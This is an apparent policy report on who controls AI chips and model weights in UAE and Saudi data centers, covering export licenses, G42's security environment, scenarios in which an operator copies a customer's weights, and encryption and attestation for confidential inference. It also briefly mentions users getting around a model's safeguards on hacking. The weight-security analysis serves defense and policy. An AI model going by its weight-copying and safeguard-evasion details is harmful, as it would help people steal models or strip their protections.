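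Humain has since invested $3 billion in xAI, shortly before SpaceX acquired xAI, according to Capital Brief's *Saudi AI company Humain invests USD3b in xAI*, and described itself as a "significant minority shareholder". The stake gives Humain some influence and a reason to protect the value of xAI's technology, but no right to copy its models. The companies linked the investment to the Saudi data center, but neither appears to have named an operator in 2026 or confirmed that construction has begun.

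### The machines Humain runs itself

Humain's partnership with Nvidia gives the American side the least control. Nvidia sells the chips and their software, and Humain owns and runs the "AI factories" built with them. Saudi officials described the first of these as a sovereign asset for training national models. Amazon also uses the name "AI factories" for dedicated systems, including the one in Riyadh, but AWS installs and manages these for governments and large companies, whereas Nvidia's customers manage their own.

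Humain made a similar deal with Nvidia's rival AMD, for 500 megawatts over five years at a cost of up to $10 billion. AMD says Humain oversees the whole delivery, including the data centers, power systems and fiber links, while AMD provides chips and software.

Humain's loans are further evidence that it buys chips on its own account. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that Humain signed two loan agreements with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund on November 8, 2026. One provides up to $293 million for chips that would use about 25 megawatts. The other provides up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. The Saudi state backs both Humain and the fund. Humain is also commissioning its own buildings, and MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) values one construction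 contract at about $1 billion.

Humain's plans are much larger than its orders. At 2 kilowatts each, the first 18,000 Nvidia chips would use about 36 megawatts, or 7% of the 500 megawatts that Nvidia and Humain planned over five years. The plans announced with Nvidia, AMD and xAI are for 500 megawatts each. The Nvidia and xAI plans may overlap, because xAI's site would use Nvidia chips. All three would fit within the 1.9 gigawatts that Humain hopes to have by 2030.

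When CSET published its comparison, nobody had disclosed a US export license for Humain's first chips. The Commerce Department's conditional approval the following month gave the US government some say over the chips but gave no American company a role in running them.

### Humain as a landlord for foreign customers

In 2026 Humain also began to offer foreign companies capacity in its data centers. In October it announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 megawatts of this would go to an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the schedule from the same report. Deployment of the first 6,000 or so chips was planned to start in late 2026. The American customer's part would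 follow in June 2027, and another 20 megawatts for Humain's own cloud a month or two later. The last two parts depended on final agreements.

The customer could be xAI, whose first phase was also to be 50 megawatts of Nvidia chips. It could equally be AWS, which has promised up to 50 megawatts in the AI Zone, or another company. Which company it is matters for custody, because AWS would probably insist on running its own cloud, while a company that rents finished servers from Humain might leave much of the maintenance to Humain's staff.

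A US lab's model could also reach a foreign data center through an intermediary. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, signed a preliminary agreement in October for up to 50 megawatts at a campus that Humain is building in Neom, a Saudi development on the Red Sea. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives a planned total of 360 megawatts, with the first operations in late 2027. An American lab that rented computing from Nebius might have its weights in a Saudi building without any contract with Humain, and would then have to rely on whatever protections Nebius had negotiated.

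### How far American control extends

These projects would differ most clearly if relations with the host broke down. Microsoft runs the Azure machines in G42's buildings and could probably shut them down and erase them remotely, as long as the network connection worked. OpenAI and Oracle would be in a similar position at Stargate UAE, though G42 might own the hardware left behind. AWS could do the same with whatever it manages in Riyadh, but some of the models and perhaps some of the chips would be Humain's. Whether xAI could do so at its Saudi site depends on who holds the administrator accounts, which neither company has disclosed. Nvidia has no role in running Humain's AI factories, so it could mainly apply pressure by withholding new chips, software updates and support.

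Chavez argues that the further the United States is from the systems that train and run models, the harder it is to notice and deal with a problem. This is a good reason to prefer American operators in ordinary times, when the main dangers are careless administrators and secret copying. He also warns that, without clear legal arrangements, the host's sovereignty over the physical assets may override American influence. An American operator therefore offers less protection against a host government willing to act openly.

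Control can also change after a site opens. Chavez gives the example of an operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips and then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each step looks acceptable by itself, but no American official has assessed the much larger site that results. The division of roles could also shift gradually, for example if a landlord's technicians slowly took over repairs from the tenant.

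Changes of ownership complicate the labels further, because a host-operated site with a new American majority owner could become American-owned on paper while the same staff kept running it. G42 is considering an American majority owner, and Humain aims to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst whom Hancock quotes, sees outside investment as Humain's way to prepare for a G42-style arrangement with Washington.

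The table is current as of early December 2026. "Probably" marks an inference from indirect evidence, and "unknown" means no public source appears to settle the point.

| Project | Owner of the building | Owner of the AI chips | Who runs the machines | State of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft | Running, with a 200-megawatt expansion due to start opening by the end of 2026 |
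| Stargate UAE | G42 | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle, as planned | First two buildings finished, use of servers unconfirmed |
| AWS and Humain AI Zone, Riyadh | Probably Humain | Unknown | AWS for the cloud, Humain for its own models | Up to 50 megawatts planned by 2028 |
| xAI and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Unknown | Unknown | xAI and Humain together, division unknown | Framework agreement, construction unconfirmed |
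| Humain's 50 megawatts for a US customer | Probably Humain | Unknown | Unknown | Planned for June 2027, subject to final agreements |
| Nvidia and Humain AI factories | Humain | Humain | Humain | Latest expansion due to start in late 2026 |
| Microsoft and G42, Kenya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Delayed, may shrink |

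## What binds G42 and Humain when they run the machines themselves?

G42 and Humain also run AI chips themselves, without an American operator. At those sites, the US government's main leverage is its control over chip exports. It can set conditions before the chips are exported and stop later shipments if the buyer breaks them. The conditions are mostly secret, and most public information about security at these sites comes from G42 and people who have worked with it.

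### The approvals of November 2025

The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the approvals it gave G42 and Humain on November 19, 2025, for up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, BIS was "engaging with the companies" about these requirements, which suggests that some details were still open at the time of the announcement.

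Neither the department nor the two companies appear to have published the requirements. In a January 2026 Middle East Institute memo, Mohammed Soliman called them a "vague mandate" and urged the department to make them public. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether any of the requirements protect the model weights of a customer who rents the machines.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

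G42 keeps its licensed American chips inside what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), which it says it developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. The fullest public description is a G42 announcement that lists kinds of control but gives no technical specification. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026) dates the announcement to late February 2026.

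Physical access controls limit who can enter the building and reach the servers, and logical access controls limit who can log in and what each account can do. G42 screens its personnel and requires strict authorization before they work with the chips. It also monitors and logs activity on the systems. G42 lists "segregation mechanisms" without explaining what they separate. They probably keep the licensed chips apart from the rest of G42's network, and one customer's work apart from another's.

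G42 says these controls align with the principles of SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security measures for US federal agencies' computer systems. Each organization picks the measures that suit its risks from more than a thousand entries, so alignment with the catalog's principles doesn't show which ones G42 adopted. The announcement names no outside body that checked the controls.

Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the servers are physically separate from the security cameras and the cooling system. Cameras and cooling controllers are small computers, often poorly protected, and an attacker who took one over could otherwise try to reach the servers from it. The computing equipment uses encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic products. G42 screens workers, customers and visitors, and bars Chinese nationals from working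 at the sites. It also collects telemetry, a constant stream of measurements from the equipment. A change in computing load could alert G42 that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

According to Semafor, G42 built these data centers using only hardware from Western countries, to rule out a Chinese backdoor. It had to remove Chinese equipment from its older sites. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched some of the Huawei equipment being removed.

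After American and Emirati officials met on March 26, 2026, the State Department endorsed G42's RTE in general terms but did not describe any inspection or test. It acknowledged G42's progress on the "already operational" system, which both governments regard as a "gold-standard framework". UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership* reproduces the full statement, and Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) confirms the wording about the RTE. The partnership's first chips had not yet arrived, so the system must have been running on hardware G42 already had.

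### The common operating picture

In the February announcement, G42 also said it intended to build a "common operating picture", a system that would continuously show where its advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. It would include a channel for dealing with regulators. According to The Next Web, Jacob Helberg of the State Department told Congress the same month that the system would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in ways that broke US export rules.

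G42 has not explained how it would verify a chip's location. Researchers have proposed sending the chip a message from a server at a known place and timing its signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond or less means the chip is at most about 100 kilometers away. G42 also plans "cryptographic mechanisms" to track computing work down to individual tokens. These might produce a tamper-resistant record of how much work each customer's model did, but the announcement is too brief to tell.

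It is unclear whether any of this is running. In the March statement, the State Department wrote that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" adding the common operating picture to the RTE. The UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* uses the present tense, saying that the system "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility" over the chips. That page is undated and covers a US-led technology coalition that the UAE joined in January 2026. The State Department's more cautious wording is better evidence because it came from the government that would use the system. No later announcement appears to confirm that the system is finished.

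### Does US law still require these controls?

The RTE grew out of export licenses. A G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company had built its security frameworks "specifically to meet and exceed license conditions". But under the July 2026 rule, G42 and Core42 no longer need licenses for advanced chips, so new shipments carry no license conditions. BIS did not mention the RTE in the rule's Federal Register text.

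According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), exporters still need a license to supply companies headquartered in China or Macau. They also need one if the chips will train a model for such a company and the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These rules would not prevent G42 from copying an American customer's model.

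G42 may still have to maintain the RTE under its older licenses, or under unpublished terms of the agreement between the two governments. When it welcomed the July rule, G42 promised to keep "rigorous safeguards" but did not mention the RTE. It is therefore uncertain whether G42 is legally required to keep the RTE running for newly delivered chips.

The July rule covers only the UAE, so Humain still needs a license for advanced chips, and the conditions attached to its approval still apply.

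### Does Humain have an equivalent?

Humain does not appear to have published anything comparable to G42's RTE. It may well have similar controls, since the Commerce Department required security and reporting from both companies, but outsiders have no list of them to examine. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper on securing exported AI chips by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, says the new chip programs of both G42 and Humain "will need trusted deployment architecture". It discusses G42's framework at length but names none for Humain.

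The paper does describe a Saudi precedent at KAUST, a research university on the Red Sea. The university imported Nvidia chips for its Shaheen III supercomputer under a US export license that required controls on AI models, checks on how people used the machine and rules for handling data. KAUST gave much of this work to a committee that had reviewed research projects since 2009. The university's outside security consultant, approved by the Commerce Department, is Alvarez & Marsal itself, so the firm has a commercial interest in presenting the project as a success. Some of the paper's authors also helped design the RTE while working for another company.

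The KAUST case shows that a Saudi institution can accept demanding American conditions. It also casts doubt on the claim in Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips* that the UAE was the only country in the region with this level of export-control compliance. But a university reviewing its own researchers has a simpler job than a company renting out tens of thousands of chips.

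Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a large AI program starting from nothing needs 12 to 36 months to reach its first verified operation. If Humain started when it received its approval, it would reach that point in November 2026 at the earliest, about when it planned to start deploying its latest Nvidia order. But Humain could have started earlier or bought outside expertise, so the estimate doesn't show whether its controls are ready.

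### Would the controls stop the operator from copying a model?

Suppose an American lab rents servers from Core42 and loads a closed model onto them, and Core42's managers then order an administrator to copy the weights from a running server. The administrator has passed the screening and is allowed to be there. The chips stay where they are, and the lab remains an approved customer doing approved work.

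The table applies each published control to this case. The last column is inferred, because G42 has not published enough to show how the controls work in detail.

| Control | What it does well | Effect on copying ordered by the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Keeps intruders away from the servers | Little, because the operator decides who enters |
| Logical access | Limits what each employee can do | Makes a lone thief's job harder, but managers can grant more access |
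| Staff screening | Excludes people with risky ties | None if the order comes from management |
| Segregation | Keeps customers and outside networks apart | Little, if the operator administers both sides |
| Telemetry on workloads | Reveals large training runs | Little, since copying a file uses almost no computing power |
| Logging | Leaves evidence of what people did | Could reveal the copying afterward |
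| Common operating picture | Shows where chips are and who uses them | Little, because neither the chips nor the customer changes |

Logging is the most useful of these for the lab, but only if the administrators can't alter the record and someone outside G42 reads it. The planned tracking of computing use might also help after a theft, because if G42 ran the stolen model on the same clusters, the records could show work that matched no customer. The records wouldn't cover a copy that G42 ran on chips outside the RTE.

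These gaps follow from the purpose of the system. American officials mainly wanted to prevent China from getting the chips or using them remotely, and the RTE treats G42 as the enforcer of the rules. To protect a customer from G42, the controls would have to limit what G42 can do. The copy-resistant interfaces that RAND requires at SL3 would do this, but G42 has not announced any. The encryption that Semafor reported could help if the customer rather than G42 held the keys.

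Even Alvarez & Marsal, a firm that promotes such frameworks, lists the protection of trained weights among the problems "not yet solved by the field" and calls proof of a chip's location "necessary but not sufficient". This admission is more credible because the rest of the firm's paper argues that the approach already works. Its general design does include controls on trained weights, but they are meant to prevent the diversion of technology to adversaries, and the operator would apply most of them. The paper's examples of G42's success, the Arabic language model JAIS 2 and the medical model Med42, came from G42's own companies and their partners. They are good evidence that developers can do serious work under the controls, but they don't test whether G42 would keep an unaffiliated developer's model safe.

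Checking how customers use the chips also conflicts with keeping their models private. An operator can inspect what goes into and comes out of a customer's system, which exposes the customer's data, or it can rely on measurements that don't reveal the content but provide less information. Alvarez & Marsal regard this problem as only partly solved. If Washington asks G42 to watch its customers more closely, G42 could also get a better view of American models.

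G42's strongest reason not to copy a model is probably the risk of losing access to chips. Its license-free access is temporary. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out that the UAE's favorable status is purely administrative, so the United States can revise it quickly. A proven theft from an American lab would put billions of dollars of construction at risk. But this deterrent depends on someone noticing the theft, and it would weaken if G42 already had all the chips it needed or expected to lose access anyway.

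G42's history is a reason to want more than deterrence. CSIS notes that much of DarkMatter reportedly became part of G42 after a public scandal in 2019. DarkMatter was a state-controlled Emirati firm that took part in hacking and mass surveillance of journalists, human rights activists and political opponents. G42 may therefore have inherited people who know how to break into computers, though this doesn't show that it would steal from a customer.

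### What outside researchers saw

The best independent account of security at a G42 site comes from four researchers who traveled to the UAE in October 2024 and published their findings through CSIS. They toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 and Microsoft representatives told them that the site's controls matched typical US commercial standards. The site had more than 100 measures from SP 800-53, plus others that the US export license required, to protect against hackers, disloyal employees and break-ins.

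The researchers found the claim plausible and saw nothing to contradict it, though they could not fully verify it. Visitors on a tour can confirm that a door has a lock or a guard, but they learn much less about who holds administrator accounts or whether anyone reads the logs. The UAE government paid for some delegation members' travel and accommodation, but not for the research or writing. RAND paid for its own participants.

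The researchers doubted that ordinary commercial security was enough, even if the claim was accurate. Such security mainly protects privacy and guards against cybercrime, and they questioned whether it would withstand a full attack by a state such as China. They pointed out that American data centers have the same weakness as the Emirati site. If US officials considered the controls inadequate, the researchers wanted them to specify what else they required.

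The visit is limited evidence about machines that G42 runs itself, because Microsoft was the customer and had its own reasons to insist on strict controls and staff to check them. A site where Core42 holds the administrator accounts might have the same locks and cameras but no American company on site to check them. No account of a comparable visit to a Humain site appears to be public.

### Why open models raise no custody question

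Some American models already run on Humain's premises without any of these risks to their weights. HUMAIN (2025) announced on August 5, 2025 that it was hosting OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B in its Saudi data centers, on a platform from Groq, an American company that makes inference chips. OpenAI had released both as open-weight models that day, so anyone can download the weights and run them. Groq (2025) offered the same two models to customers worldwide through its own cloud.

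Humain has a readable copy of these weights, but anyone can download one. Nobody needs to steal them, and OpenAI can't withdraw them now that it has published the files. The announcement is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has trusted Humain with a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT.

Hosting an open model can still involve secrets. Customers send it private questions and documents, which the operator may be able to read. A company can also train an open model further on its own confidential data, which produces new, unpublished weights. If it runs them on Humain's machines, it has to rely on the operator's controls, just as the owner of a closed model would.

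## Which models are sent abroad, and who decides?

The developer of a closed model can keep the weights at home and serve foreign customers over the internet, so a host country can copy only the models that someone has chosen to place in its data centers. Developers make most of these choices, though the US government can overrule them. The best-documented case is OpenAI's service in the UAE, which offered a single older model for months before OpenAI added newer ones.

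### OpenAI's models on chips in the UAE

OpenAI offers organizations data residency, which stores their conversations and files in a chosen region, and inference residency, which also runs the model on AI chips in that region. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*, from August 2026, reported that the UAE had joined the United States and Europe as the only regions with inference residency. At that point the service ran only GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* noted that it excluded the newer GPT-5.6 family.

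The promise covers only the work done on AI chips. Logging users in, routing requests and extracting text from uploaded files may still happen elsewhere. But the chips can't compute an answer without the weights in their memory, so OpenAI or a company working for it must have put a copy of each available model in the UAE.

Successive versions of OpenAI's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* confirm the August reports and show what changed afterward. OpenAI had listed the service by early June, so it was older than the press coverage suggested.

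| Time in 2026 | Models available in ChatGPT with UAE inference residency | Newer OpenAI models not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| Late August | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 family |
| Late October | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | Rest of the GPT-5.6 family, GPT-6 |
| Late November | GPT-5.6 family | GPT-6 |

In June and August, the GPT-5.2 limit also applied to the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. Later versions of the page don't cover the API, which has a separate article, so the November list is good evidence only for ChatGPT.

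OpenAI does not explain on the page why the UAE got older models. It may have been cautious about security, but it may also have had few chips there or needed time to adapt each model to the local machines. The missing features look more like the result of an ordinary rollout. Image generation was unavailable under UAE inference residency in August and October, but OpenAI had dropped that restriction by late November. Several other features, including workspace agents, were still missing then.

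Countries don't seem to have received the service in order of trust either. Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia, all close US allies, had only data residency in late November. OpenAI might still run models in those countries without promising customers it will.

### Whose machines run the service?

OpenAI has not named the building, the owner of the chips or the company that runs them. The best clue is a November 2025 Middle East AI News article about the earlier storage service, *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers*. It reported that customers could store their data in Microsoft's Azure data centers in the UAE, and that OpenAI might later use its own local infrastructure.

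The service probably didn't start out running at Stargate UAE, since it was available by early June, six months before Nagraj reported that the site's first buildings were complete. In August, tbreak wrote that the launch came as Stargate UAE was starting to come online, but it didn't say that the service ran there.

Azure is therefore the most plausible guess for the first months, because Microsoft already ran licensed AI chips in the country and stored OpenAI's customer data. If the guess is right, the weights were on machines that Microsoft ran, probably in a building that G42 owned. G42 was also among the Emirati organizations already using OpenAI's technology, so it may have both used the service and owned the building where it ran. But a company can store data in one place and run models in another, and OpenAI could have rented chips from Oracle or Core42 instead. OpenAI could also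 have moved some of the work to Stargate UAE when it added newer models in the autumn.

### OpenAI's policy for partner countries

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE under a program called OpenAI for Countries. In a short, undated statement on security in that program, the company promises continuous oversight of everyone who can reach its information systems, intellectual property or models, and says that "no individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval."

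The statement gives OpenAI a veto but does not specify how OpenAI will use it. OpenAI could approve Oracle's administrators or a G42 technician who repairs servers. The statement also does not define access, so it may not cover a technician who replaces failed drives without logging in. OpenAI lists hardware-backed security and strong cryptography among its protections but does not describe how it would apply them at a particular site.

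The second promise concerns the choice of model. OpenAI accepts that some advanced models may be too risky for certain places. It says it will evaluate each new model before deployment, judging the risks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI followed this policy, the GPT-5.6 family passed such a review before it reached the UAE. The statement doesn't set a risk threshold, name any unsuitable countries or provide for an outside reviewer. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in approving new models, because customers who need local processing would rather have the latest one.

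The known terms of Microsoft's contract with G42 cover customer checks, compliance reviews and penalties rather than which models may enter the country. If xAI trains frontier models at its planned Saudi site, their weights would be in Saudi Arabia before the public could use the models.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

The Biden administration tried to limit which models companies could send abroad. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for limiting chip exports by country, also created an export control category for model weights. The category covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a scale that few if any models had reached at the time, but excluded models whose weights anyone could download.

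*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) says the rule restricted where companies could store weights and set safeguards for the data centers that held them. One safeguard was to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Cloud companies often use software to divide a server among several customers, and flaws in that software sometimes let one customer see another's data. Using a separate server prevents this, but it doesn't protect the weights from the operator's own staff.

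Shah, a former national security official at the Commerce Department, and Feldman are most worried about colocation, in which several companies rent space in the same building. They estimate that it accounts for more than 90% of public data centers worldwide and about a fifth of computing capacity. Local contractors often swap equipment in these buildings, and one could plant a device near an American company's machines or replace a part with an altered one. A lab that rents a few racks abroad to be near its customers is probably at greater risk than one that fills a whole building, as OpenAI might at Stargate UAE.

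The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. The difference could matter if a later administration wanted to revive the rule, but for now companies don't have to follow its limits on weights.

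### What applies to a company's own site abroad

If an American lab copies its weights from Texas to servers it runs in Abu Dhabi, this ordinarily counts as an export because the weights have left the country, even though the lab owns them and controls the servers in both places. But an export needs a license only if a rule requires one. Now that the Diffusion Rule's category is gone, there appears to be no general license requirement for sending closed weights to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

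Some limits remain. For example, a company can't knowingly supply military intelligence agencies in China or Russia without a license. The unpublished conditions on chip approvals may also restrict what the owners run on the chips. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a "voluntary framework" for developers of frontier models that the administration reportedly completed in early August 2026 and declined to make public. Outsiders can't check whether the framework includes terms about foreign sites.

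The government's strongest tool is the "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a particular export. The Commerce Department doesn't have to write a public rule first, and the requirement can take effect the same day.

### The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed such a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic would need a license before exporting two of those models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or transferring either one to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement included transfers to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

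Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government seems to have feared that users could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the Mythos 5 requirement, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether.

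OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 to about 20 vetted partners. The Commerce Department then cleared a wider release, Stan (2026) reported on July 8 in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. GPT-5.6 was still missing from the UAE service at the end of August, so the limited first release can't fully explain the delay there.

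Most of the legal argument over the Anthropic letter was about remote use. For years BIS had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export, because the software did not move. A person who sends Claude a question never receives the weights. This argument largely does not apply to hosting abroad, where the weights do cross the border. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls weights "the cleanest fit for the export control authorities". The Anthropic letter also covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review. Commerce would therefore have a stronger case for stopping a shipment of weights to Abu Dhabi than it had for cutting off a user in Canada.

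The case would still be uncertain. Under the export rules, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified which items the two models were required for. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order, but Commerce withdrew the order less than three weeks after issuing it.

The episode is good evidence that Washington can block a named model at very short notice, including its transfer to the developer's own site abroad. It reveals little about the government's view of Gulf data centers, because the order applied to every foreign country equally and the public explanations concerned what users might do with the models. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress the decision rested on "the risks of the dissemination of the model". That phrase could include the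 spread of weights, but he doesn't appear to have mentioned foreign hosting. The published accounts also don't establish whether Anthropic had copies of either model outside the United States.

Such an order also works only through the company that receives it. Anthropic could switch the models off within hours because it controlled access to them, but it could not have switched off any readable copy a host government had already made. The episode may even have made such a copy more attractive, because foreign governments saw that Washington could suddenly take away a model they relied on.

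### Is it safer to send an older model?

Sending an older model limits the damage from theft, whether or not that was OpenAI's reason. If someone had copied GPT-5.2 from the UAE in August, OpenAI would still have had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Paying customers would have had little reason to prefer the stolen model, and security teams could have used newer models to defend against it.

How much a thief gains by stealing a model's weights depends on what it could get without stealing. The obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which some companies are equipped to run in the UAE. Telnyx announced in *UAE Data Residency and AI Inference Now Live* (2026) that it runs AI models on its own chips in Dubai. The thief's head start is roughly the time by which open models trail the best closed ones, minus the age of the stolen model.

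GPT-5.6 was about five months old in late November, counting from its first limited release, and GPT-5.2 was about eight months old in late August. The gap between open and closed models varies by task, so the calculation uses two example values, three months and seven:

- GPT-5.6 with a seven-month gap: 7 − 5 = a head start of 2 months
- GPT-5.6 with a three-month gap: 3 − 5 = −2, so open models are already ahead
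- GPT-5.2 with a seven-month gap: 7 − 8 = −1, so open models are ahead here too

By this measure, stealing GPT-5.2 in August would have given a thief almost no head start. OpenAI's later upgrade made the service more useful but reduced the protection from the model's age. The newest model in the service was about eight months old in August and about five months old in November. Any head start would disappear within a few months as open models improved.

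But a model's age is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, an earlier version of one of the models that Washington restricted in June, completed it in three. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is more capable. By late October GPT-5.5 was running on chips in the UAE, so OpenAI had placed a model there with hacking skills close to those of Mythos Preview. The same article says that Chinese labs released comparable open models around the week of the order, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove they had caught up with Mythos.

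A thief would also gain more than a head start of some months. They could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Anyone can do the same with open models, so the theft adds the most harm where the stolen model is clearly better than open ones at something dangerous. The weights could also reveal design choices that OpenAI still uses in its newer models, or help an attacker find attacks that work on them. This information might stay valuable after the stolen model was no longer ahead of open ones.

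Sending only older models abroad also works only at sites that serve customers. A lab can't train its next model on an old one's weights alone, and it would want its best model for automated research. Even for customer service, the cost of a large site makes the policy harder to maintain. Running older models for a few organizations that need local processing may take only a modest number of chips, but Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt would be harder to fill with older models because most customers want the newest ones. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it would keep its newest models out of the full cluster.

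## Who holds the encryption keys and the administrator accounts?

When a developer places a closed model abroad, control of the weights depends on who can decrypt them and who can log in to the machines that run the model. These are often different companies.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes how to deliver a model to machines that someone else owns. The model's developer first encrypts the weights with a data key, a random number typically 256 bits long. It then encrypts the data key with another key, which stays inside a key management service. The developer can send the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key together to storage at the site.

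Staff who manage that storage can't read either file, but they can copy both and could keep the copies for years in case the key leaked. The data key is only 32 bytes long, so a limit on outgoing traffic doesn't protect it. Even at one megabit per second, the key could be sent out in about a quarter of a millisecond. Encrypting the file protects only that copy, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup elsewhere can defeat the whole system.

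A server has to prove what it is before it gets the key, a process engineers call attestation. As the server starts up, its security hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads, beginning with the lowest-level code. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a built-in secret, and the server sends the signed record to the key service.

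Nobody can read the weights at this point, but whoever writes the approved software decides what happens to them later. If the cloud provider builds that software alone, the developer can't be sure it has no hidden function for revealing the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest letting both sides inspect the source code, build the program separately and compare the results. Attestation shows only which software started, so it can't reveal whether someone is physically near the machine.

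The key service compares the fingerprints with a list that the developer has approved. If they match, it encrypts the data key so that only that server can decrypt it, then sends it. Staff who run the network see only encrypted traffic. People who can edit the approved list or the service's permissions have the most power at this step, because they could authorize a different machine without seeing the key.

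The server then decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its AI chips. Storage encryption no longer protects them, because the chips need the unencrypted numbers to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they aren't yet practical for models of this size. On an ordinary server, an administrator with full control of the operating system can read the memory. *CloakLM* explains that the weights stay there for as long as the service runs. A developer can therefore block the next start by withdrawing the key, but the copies already in memory remain until someone stops the servers.

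A large site makes many readable copies of a model. If each copy occupies eight chips, the 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 could hold 35,000 ÷ 8 = 4,375 copies at once. The key service would have to answer many requests every time the operator restarted the cluster.

Data center staff replace failed parts, install updates, collect fault reports and dispose of old drives. A discarded drive contains only encrypted files, as long as the software never wrote decrypted weights to it. Work on a running server is more sensitive because its memory holds a readable copy of the weights.

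### Where the keys can be

Cloud companies offer several arrangements for holding encryption keys. The hardware security modules in the table are tamper-resistant devices that use keys internally and are designed never to export them.

| Arrangement | Who controls decryption | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-held | The cloud company | Stolen drives, a curious landlord | Misuse by the cloud company, or a legal order to it |
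| Customer-held | The customer sets the rules, often in a service that the cloud company runs | The cloud company's ordinary staff | An intruder in the customer's administrator account |
| Held outside the country | The developer or its agent abroad | Orders to local staff to release a key | Copies already in memory, and outages if the connection fails |
| Hardware security module | Whoever has authority to give the module commands | Copying of the key itself | Improper commands from an authorized person |

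A hardware security module determines how a key is stored but not who can use the key, so companies can combine it with any of the other arrangements. If a host company's staff controlled the module, they could use it to decrypt a model even though they could never extract the key.

"Customer-held" is also ambiguous. AWS says many of its services let customers manage keys that AWS operators can't access, and that customers can keep keys outside its cloud. If a lab rents the servers, the lab is the customer and its keys protect its model. In the AI Zone in Riyadh, however, Humain is a customer of AWS. Humain's keys would protect Humain's own models, while AWS or the developer would presumably control the keys to any closed American model on the same site.

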